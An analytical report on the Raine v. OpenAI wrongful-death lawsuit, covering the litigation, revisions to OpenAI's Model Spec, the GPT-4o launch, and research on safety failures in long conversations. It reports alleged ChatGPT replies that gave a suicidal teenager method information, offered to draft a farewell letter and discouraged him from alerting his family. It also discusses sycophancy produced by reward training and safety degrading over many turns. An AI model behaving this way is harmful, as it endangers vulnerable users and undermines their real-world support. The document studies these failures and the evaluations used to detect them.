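# Raine v. OpenAI as a case study in AI alignment and deployment safety

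## The lawsuit, the disputed facts and where the case stands

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful death lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in the San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The parents are suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. They allege that ChatGPT deepened Adam's isolation, gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Most of what the public knows about the facts comes from the filings of these two sides, and each side chose what to quote. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988.)

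When the Raines sued, Megan Garcia was already pursuing a similar suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son (Fortune, 2025). But the Raines' case concerns the most widely used chatbot in the world, and it depends on why a released model might behave differently from the way its developer intended, a question that people working on AI alignment also ask.

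### How ChatGPT works

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. At that stage the model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer or decline questions. OpenAI then trains it on example conversations and with a reward signal, a score the model learns to increase. Developers often base this score on people's ratings of the model's answers. This later stage includes safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse, redirect or take care on dangerous subjects such as self-harm. A known weakness of ratings is that if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

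Since May 2024, OpenAI has published its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The rules guide the people who design the training rather than controlling the model directly, and the trained model follows them more or less consistently. Its behaviour with real users can therefore depart from the text, and the text does not show by how much.

Safeguards can also be separate from the model. A moderation classifier, for example, scores messages for categories such as self-harm, usually with a number indicating its degree of confidence. The developer decides whether a high score leads to a log entry, a crisis message, the end of the conversation, human review, or no action. A classifier that scores each message or image separately can also miss a danger that would be obvious to anyone who had read the preceding weeks of conversation.

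### From September 2024 to April 2025

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarised the complaint on the day it was filed. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. By late autumn he was writing to it about suicidal thoughts. The parents allege that the replies at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 also included information about suicide methods. They say that in March he told the chatbot he had attempted suicide, and that by then he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation to the next, had recorded that he was 16.

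The parents base their allegation about isolation on particular exchanges. In one, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign at home so that someone would find it and stop him. The reply, as the parents quote it, urged him not to and offered the conversation as the place where someone would see him. The parents' account also includes replies that advised him to get medical attention. Adam died on 11 April, and his parents found the conversations on his phone afterwards.

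In the passage that Hendrix reproduces, the Raines' lawyers say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. They report that 377 messages were flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also say that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet an image that Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk.

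The lawyers attribute these figures to OpenAI's own systems, which they say tracked the conversations in real time. But the public has the figures from the plaintiffs, who wrote the complaint before either side could compel documents from the other. If OpenAI's systems produced the classifier scores at the time, the company had a warning and did not act on it. If the lawyers obtained the scores later, by running the chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers, the scores show only that the tool could have raised a warning.

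The count of mentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply that gives a suicide hotline number adds to the 1,275 just as a harmful reply does, and a chatbot's replies usually run longer than a user's messages. The flags bear more directly on the parents' argument that OpenAI could have intervened and chose not to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not use it for conversations about self-harm.

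### The claims and OpenAI's answer

The Raines bring claims for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices. Under strict liability, OpenAI would be responsible for a defective design or a failure to warn even if it had taken reasonable care, whereas negligence requires proof that it had not taken such care. The strict liability claims depend on a court treating a chatbot as a product, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

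Adam's parents allege that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say that GPT-4o's sycophancy made him dependent on it, and that OpenAI built the model for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune that the case would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

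The parents want damages and a court order requiring stronger safety measures, age verification and parental controls. More unusually, they ask that OpenAI delete models and training data it built without appropriate safeguards from conversations with Adam and other minors, and that it keep auditable records of where its data comes from.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct rather than recklessness. They claimed that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the self-harm rules in its Model Spec before Adam's death. A finding of deliberate wrongdoing would strengthen a case for punitive damages, but the plaintiffs would also have more to prove, because evidence that a rule changed does not establish what the people who changed it knew or intended.

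OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform and a website, that he had used fictional pretexts for some requests, and that he had written that people close to him ignored him when he reached out to them. It further argued that he had broken the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

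Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts count against any claim that ChatGPT started the crisis, but they count for less against the claim that it made an existing crisis worse. Self-harm safeguards exist for people with such a history. The referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI took care, but "more than 100" is the company's own count, and like the plaintiffs' 1,275, it leaves out what came before and after each instance. Both counts could be accurate, because a model can recommend a crisis line and later contradict that advice in the same conversation. OpenAI itself has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. The terms-of-use argument, whatever its legal force, seems the least persuasive on safety, because a developer that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it.

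Edelson replied for the family that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, whom it faulted for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. He also said that OpenAI had no explanation for the chatbot's replies in the last hours of Adam's life. OpenAI had earlier asked the family for footage from Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees, a request Edelson called "despicable".

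### The coordinated proceeding

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died, aged 17 to 48, and three concern adults who survived. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare the Raines' original complaint but no longer represents them. On 14 November the two groups petitioned to have one judge manage all eight cases, including Raine, arguing that they all involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

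The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the petition and warns that it is partisan. The warning is especially relevant to Raine because lawyers for other families wrote the petition, and they describe Adam's injuries in the same stock phrase they use for the other deaths, beginning with "AI-related delusional disorder". The complaint that Hendrix summarises is about dependence and encouragement, not delusion. According to the petition, four of the later suits add a claim that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against aiding suicide, but it lists no such claim for the Raines.

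OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. His order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists twelve cases, including Raine. The cases form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as thirteen, perhaps because it includes a case that the plaintiffs submitted but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

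The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions or continue their disputes over the pleadings, but they still had to negotiate in good faith over unfinished discovery. The order made OpenAI's pending motion for a stay unnecessary. Coordination meant at least some delay for the Raines, whose case was the oldest, but it did not merge their claims with anyone else's. Under California law, a coordinating judge handles matters that the cases share, such as the questioning of the same OpenAI employees, and can still allow each family a separate trial.

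The proceeding has grown since. *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an announcement by the plaintiffs' firm Lanier Law Firm, lists 19 coordinated suits. By a hearing in late July 2026 there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more on 14 October, the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group expects its new cases to join JCCP 5431.

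In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He reasoned that the state proceedings would not resolve all of the suit's claims. Like Murphy's order, the ruling is procedural, and neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective or contributed to a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) reports that the families in San Francisco do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

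### What the complaint and the chat logs can establish

When a defendant challenges a complaint early on, the judge asks whether the facts it alleges would support a legal claim if they were true. Even a ruling in the Raines' favour at that stage would therefore not decide whether those facts are true.

The chat logs are better evidence. If authentic, they are a direct record of how GPT-4o, deployed after its safety training, replied to a 16-year-old user. One such reply is enough to refute a claim that the model would never produce it, but it cannot establish how often the model replies that way to other users or why it did so here. Possible causes include the reward signal, a change in the written rules, the length of the conversation and the stored memories, and distinguishing between them requires internal documents or experiments. Quoted replies may also read differently when the preceding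 messages are restored, which could help either side.

Causation is harder still. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not be the only cause. But a jury must still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on which alternative it considers. The complaint, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted it, compares ChatGPT with a trusted human who might have responded with concern and encouraged Adam to get professional help. A jury could instead consider a ChatGPT that ended such conversations, or no chatbot at all. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier history and his other sources of information matters most if the alternative is no chatbot.

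The logs cannot settle this, because they record only what Adam typed and what ChatGPT replied. This also limits OpenAI, because its claims that he had earlier suicidal thoughts and that people ignored him rest largely on what he told the chatbot. Medical records and testimony from people who knew him could confirm or contradict those claims, and experts will disagree about what the evidence means. The lawyers who petitioned to coordinate the cases expect to question at least 15 experts across the first eight, and consider it virtually inevitable that each side will ask the judge to exclude the other's experts.

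## What OpenAI's documents show about its written rules and the launch of GPT-4o

The Raines' claim of intentional misconduct rests on two changes to OpenAI's written rules on self-harm. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI dropped a duty to refuse in May 2024 and took self-harm off a list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI published all three sets of rules, so this part of the case does not depend on which chat logs either side chose. The rules support some of the plaintiffs' account and contradict some of it.

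### Three versions of the self-harm rule

| Version | Requests for harmful content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | No instruction in the passage the plaintiffs quote |
| Model Spec of 8 May 2024 | The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule that users cannot override) | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" (a default) |
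| Model Spec of 12 February 2025 | The same ban, still beyond override, with a duty to urge immediate help if danger is imminent | Similar guidance at greater length, with "never change or quit the conversation" and a warning against normalising harmful behaviour (a default) |

OpenAI used the 2022 guidelines, published as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, in the later training that shapes ChatGPT's answers. The guidelines called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content. The plaintiffs read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the definition they quote is narrower and concerns content that promotes or depicts it. A user who writes that he is thinking about suicide has not necessarily requested such content, and the quoted passage does not specify how ChatGPT should have answered him.

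The first Model Spec, which OpenAI (2024) released as a draft five days before GPT-4o, separated rules from defaults. Rules covered high-stakes situations and nobody outside OpenAI could override them, whereas developers and users could change defaults. The ban on enabling self-harm was a rule, and the instruction to stay in the conversation was a default that referred readers back to the ban. In their press summary, *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs call staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one, but in OpenAI's text, the ban takes priority. In its example of a user asking about suicide methods, the correct reply declines to provide them and points the user to help.

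In the May draft, the self-harm ban shared a heading with the ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recommended splitting them because one was much more important to follow precisely than the other. OpenAI (2025) split them in February, keeping weapons under "disallowed content" and moving self-harm to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The self-harm ban kept its wording and rank, but the new heading sounds weaker, and the plaintiffs see the move as a downgrade.

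The *News Alert* therefore wrongly says that OpenAI replaced the ban with an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm. That instruction is a separate rule, which OpenAI illustrated with cases such as a gas leak and unsteady scaffolding. In their complaint, the plaintiffs concede that the ban remained but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

The plaintiffs also say that the rush to launch produced contradictory rules, because the model had to refuse suicide requests but could not ask users what they intended. However, the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The restriction on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 version, in a passage on illicit behaviour. It would have made little difference in Adam's case, since the plaintiffs say he had stated his intentions repeatedly.

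OpenAI has revised the rules several times since. It issued a new version on 27 October 2025, five days after the Raines announced their amended complaint (OpenAI, 2025). In December it added principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes safeguards that make the model take extra care with self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).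 A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's interpretation of a user's intent. This is relevant to the Raines' complaint that GPT-4o assumed innocent intent each time, regardless of what Adam had already told it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

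### Why tell a model to stay in the conversation?

Jay Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The rule also has an ordinary justification, since cutting off someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts can be jarring and may make that person less willing to tell anyone else. OpenAI's examples fit this justification. In both versions of the Model Spec, one of the wrong replies to a suicidal user expresses discomfort and changes the subject, while the right reply offers sympathy, suggests talking to a trusted person and gives crisis numbers. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also trains its Claude models to answer distress with empathy and to refer people to professionals and others they trust.

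A company can adopt a rule for good clinical reasons and also profit from it. In the part of the complaint about the rule changes, the lawyers infer a commercial motive from wording and timing, and quote no internal message that states it. They do reproduce an October 2025 post in which Altman wrote that restrictions adopted for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users. But he wrote it six months after Adam's death and was describing later restrictions.

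It seems fairer to criticise the rule "Never change or quit the conversation" for having no exception for a user who has already attempted suicide, and no point at which the model should discuss only how to get help. OpenAI could have forbidden abrupt refusals without allowing open-ended conversation. The complaint cites a group of clinicians who recommended a similar approach in September 2025. They said ChatGPT should respond to any suicidal thought by saying that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support the user needs, and that the user should contact a trusted person or a crisis line.

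### A bad rule, a rule the model did not learn, or a warning nobody acted on

People often describe the case as a gap between specification and behaviour, a phrase that covers three different failures. OpenAI may have written a bad rule, one that would cause harm even if the model followed it perfectly. It may have written a sound rule that the model did not learn to follow. Or its classifiers may have detected the danger without any person or automatic system acting on it. Rewriting the Model Spec would help only with the first of these failures.

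The most serious allegations mostly describe ChatGPT breaking a sound rule. The plaintiffs say it gave Adam information about methods, offered to help him write a farewell letter and urged him not to leave a sign for his family. Both versions of the Model Spec prohibited enabling or encouraging self-harm and instructed the model to encourage users to seek support.

The lawyers argue that these replies instead followed the February guidance, which they reduce to acknowledging the emotion, reassuring the user and continuing the conversation. The replies resemble that summary, but it omits the instructions to avoid normalising harmful behaviour and to direct people towards help. The model may have learned the guidance's warm manner better than its limits, which would still be a failure of training.

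A bad rule better explains why the conversations went on for hours, night after night, after Adam had disclosed suicide attempts. It may also explain part of the alleged isolation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had made more explicit that models should support users' real-world relationships. OpenAI called this a longstanding goal, but the change suggests that its earlier guidance was not clear enough.

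The Model Spec governs what the model replies, not what the company does with a classifier score, so it did not cover how OpenAI should respond to the 377 flagged messages. If the lawyers are right that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and stepped in, a better rule or better training would not have fixed its failure to do so. The final image was a detection failure, because it scored 0% and gave OpenAI no warning to act on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, describes another safeguard, which automatically blocks replies that classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training. If that safeguard was running in April, it missed the replies the Raines quote.

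The plaintiffs' arguments conflict on this point. They rely on OpenAI's admission that safety training can degrade in long conversations, but they also call that explanation a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. They add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, which, if true, means conversation length cannot be the whole explanation.

### Did the February change make things worse?

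As evidence that it did, the lawyers cite figures in the *News Alert*. They say that in January 2025 Adam had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language. By March he had 200 a day, 11% of them with such language, and by April he had 300 a day, 17% of them with such language.

These figures describe one user before and after a date, with no comparison group. The share would also have risen if Adam's condition had worsened while the model stayed the same, or if he had come to confide in ChatGPT more. The plaintiffs also say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam in January, so the February revision cannot have caused the first of the replies they most object to.

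We also cannot tell from a document's date when the model changed. In the May 2024 draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts came from documents it had already used in training. In February 2025 it wrote that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It said much the same of the October 2026 version, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

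The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the other counts. If a "chat" means a message, 17% of 300 is about 50 messages a day, or 350 a week. But according to the complaint, the classifier flagged just over 20 a week in April. The lawyers may have used a much broader definition of self-harm language, though the *News Alert* does not include their definition. Or 300 may have been a peak, since they write elsewhere that Adam sent over 300 messages "in a single day".

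A better test would be to replay the same conversations many times with saved versions of GPT-4o from before and after February, and compare how often each version broke the self-harm rule. OpenAI could also compare similar users before and after they received an updated model. It would have the data for this, and the plaintiffs can ask for it in discovery.

### How well models follow their specifications

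Research on other models makes a failure of training plausible. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published specifications. It extracted individual statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The test was rather lenient, because the judges included the developers' own models, which may share the blind spots of the models they judge.

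In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied which training carries over to new situations, using older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, also helped.

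Although none of these experiments involved a suicidal teenager, they suggest how GPT-4o could have learned to decline a blunt question about suicide, like the example in the Model Spec, without learning to apply the same rule in a months-long exchange that looked nothing like that example.

### The launch of GPT-4o

The Raines also blame the release schedule. They allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

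Independent reporting supports the account of a rushed launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests before a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. One employee told the paper that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe ...". In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference and gave staff nine days for testing.

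The plaintiffs also quote a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, calling the schedule "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". They leave out that this person told the Post a week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The complaint gives no source for its claim that Altman personally overruled his staff.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike resigned within days of it, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint says the rushed launch triggered both departures. Leike's statement is good evidence about the company's priorities, but he co-led a team working on how to control much more capable future systems, and the shortage of computing power he described affected that research.

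OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o, called a system card, in August 2024, the month before Adam started using ChatGPT. The card lists the catastrophic risks that the preparedness team tested: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. Months of extra work on these would have revealed little about how GPT-4o treats a depressed 16-year-old. More than 100 outside testers also examined the model between March and June 2024, and self-harm was one of many subjects they covered. The card also discusses emotional reliance. OpenAI had noticed testers using language that suggested a bond with the model. It wrote that such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact, and it called for further study.

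More self-harm testing would probably have missed the problem too if it had used only isolated prompts. The complaint cites OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways. Still, OpenAI had no reason to look further after a perfect score on isolated prompts. A test in which a simulated teenager returned for multi-turn conversations over several weeks, with the memory feature on, would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

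In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's intended behaviour. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress. Such work was evidently feasible by 2025, but that alone does not prove that a reasonable developer would have done it before May 2024.

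GPT-4o had been public for almost eleven months when Adam died. This weakens the argument that one rushed week caused his death, because OpenAI had time after the launch to run the missing tests, retrain the model or withdraw it. But OpenAI also had longer to notice the problem. On the day Adam died, Altman told a TED conference that the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Releasing systems this way protects users only if the company looks for signs of harm and acts on them.

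The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024. They allege this "on information and belief", which means they believe it but do not know it first-hand. OpenAI publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Its dated internal reports could show when it learned this and what it decided to do before that acknowledgment.

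## What experiments and usage data show about long conversations and sycophancy

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an explanation of how ChatGPT's safeguards can fail. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many messages this takes or how often it happens. Researchers have since answered some of these questions, though mostly for other models and with simulated users.

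### Why a long conversation might weaken safety training

A language model computes each reply from the text it receives, which includes the developer's instructions, any stored memories and the conversation so far. After several hundred messages, most of that text is the conversation, and the model wrote about half of the messages.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that developers mostly train models for safety on short examples and rate each reply in isolation. A model trained this way sees few examples of changing course on the two-hundredth turn. Earlier replies can also influence later ones, because a language model learns to continue a text consistently. If it has already made a partial concession, or has spent weeks writing as a close friend, a similar reply fits the text better than a sudden refusal.

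Memory carries some of the effects of long conversations into new chats. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could also protect users, because without it ChatGPT starts a new chat with no record of what they disclosed earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. A memory feature that kept a user's tastes and nicknames but not his disclosures would have the risks of memory without this protection.

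### Exposure and degradation

Long conversations would produce more failures even if safety training did not weaken, because they contain more replies. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then about 1% over ten replies and about 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000).

Degradation means that the rate of harmful replies itself rises as the conversation goes on. If it climbed steadily from 0.1% at the start to 1% by the thousandth reply, the user could expect five or six harmful replies, instead of the one expected at a constant 0.1%.

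If a "chat" in the plaintiffs' figures means a message, Adam would have received 1,000 replies in about five days in March 2025. That volume alone could explain some harmful replies, but it explains a long run of similar ones less well. Such a run suggests that the failures were not independent and that each harmful reply made the next more likely.

The two problems need different remedies. To reduce exposure, a developer has to lower the error rate everywhere or limit how long people use the product. To address degradation, it can train and test the model on long conversations, or use a separate system to review the whole exchange. OpenAI could have estimated exposure without any research, from the failure rate per reply and the number of messages its heaviest users sent.

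### What longer tests found

Single-prompt tests cannot detect whether a chatbot's responses get worse over a long conversation. In a RAND study published on the same day as the lawsuit, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, but they handled the middle groups inconsistently. The 3,000 replies from each chatbot were enough to detect fairly rare failures, but only in first replies to those 30 questions.

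Multi-turn evaluations come closer to the conditions in the Raine case, but in many of them other factors change as the conversation gets longer. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm and ran them on four models, including GPT-5. This produced 8,640 conversations. Of the replies it scored, an automated judge rated 37% as likely to make matters worse and 53% as likely to help. But the simulated users' conditions worsened as the conversations went on, so later turns were also harder. The judge saw each reply without the preceding conversation and could have missed harm that depended on it.

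*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied conversation length directly. Ten models played an AI companion in 1,300 scenarios, while another model played a user who pressed for a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. A judge marked a conversation unsafe if the companion showed that behaviour at any point. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were marked unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations.

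Longer conversations give models more chances to fail, so the failure rate for whole conversations would rise with length even if the models did not degrade. If every turn carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the seven-turn conversations would have been unsafe. Done separately for each model, the same calculation overestimates failures for nine of the ten. The last two turns also produced only 16% of the first failures in seven-turn conversations, although the most vulnerable scenarios had probably failed by then. One-turn tests can still miss many of these failures, since 84% of them came after the first turn.

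It also found large differences between models. At seven turns, GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model Adam used, was unsafe in 50% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026.

Salmani and Lewis provide better evidence of degradation because they scored every reply. They tested three models with a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, either about specialised medical advice or about weapons. A safety classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe replies at three points in the conversation.

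| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Exposure cannot produce this pattern, because the score at each point covers only the replies at that point. Increasingly blatant requests don't seem to explain it either, because the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look harmless to the classifier and still pursue the original aim indirectly.

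Most of the fall came within six replies, so safety training can weaken without months of conversation. But the experiment used fairly small open models, and neither request was about self-harm. The simulated user also only pressed for a forbidden answer, whereas Adam, according to the complaint, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and companionship as well. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation plausible for GPT-4o, but it did not measure how much GPT-4o degraded. GPT-4o's lower score on OpenAI's multi-turn self-harm tests is more directly relevant to the case, though it does not isolate the effect of conversation length.

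### OpenAI's later figures and an independent check

By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had chosen because failure was likely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports this figure, does not give the number of turns or specify whether the figure refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply were 95% reliable and failures were independent, about 92% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

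Clinicians who compared replies in difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of clinical judgement.

OpenAI next worked on risk that builds up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. To address the gap between chats that OpenAI had described the previous August, ChatGPT also began to use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that are written by a separate model and kept for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the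 default model, safe responses improved by 39% in self-harm cases that spanned several conversations.

OpenAI's tests have also become more demanding. In its system card for GPT-5.1, the company describes them as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so they directly test whether earlier turns lead a new model to respond badly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, and with an August update it published its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18.

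In an independent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on.

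GPT-4o's decline resembles OpenAI's hotline example, and this time the test used the actual product. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and it concerns delusions, not suicide. Each chat ran in temporary mode, so the researchers could not examine the effect of memory.

They also repeated the conversations through the API, the interface that outside developers use to access a model. GPT-4o suggested help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is easier to automate, but their results may not match what ChatGPT users see.

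A safeguard can act too late even in the ordinary interface. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) put simulated users in crisis into 20-turn conversations with commercial companion chatbots. In one case, a content filter did not interrupt until turn 18, and the harmful exchange resumed on the next turn. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not show how common such delays are.

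### How training produces sycophancy

The Raines blame GPT-4o's sycophancy as well as the length of the conversations. OpenAI gave the clearest account of how training can cause sycophancy after an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

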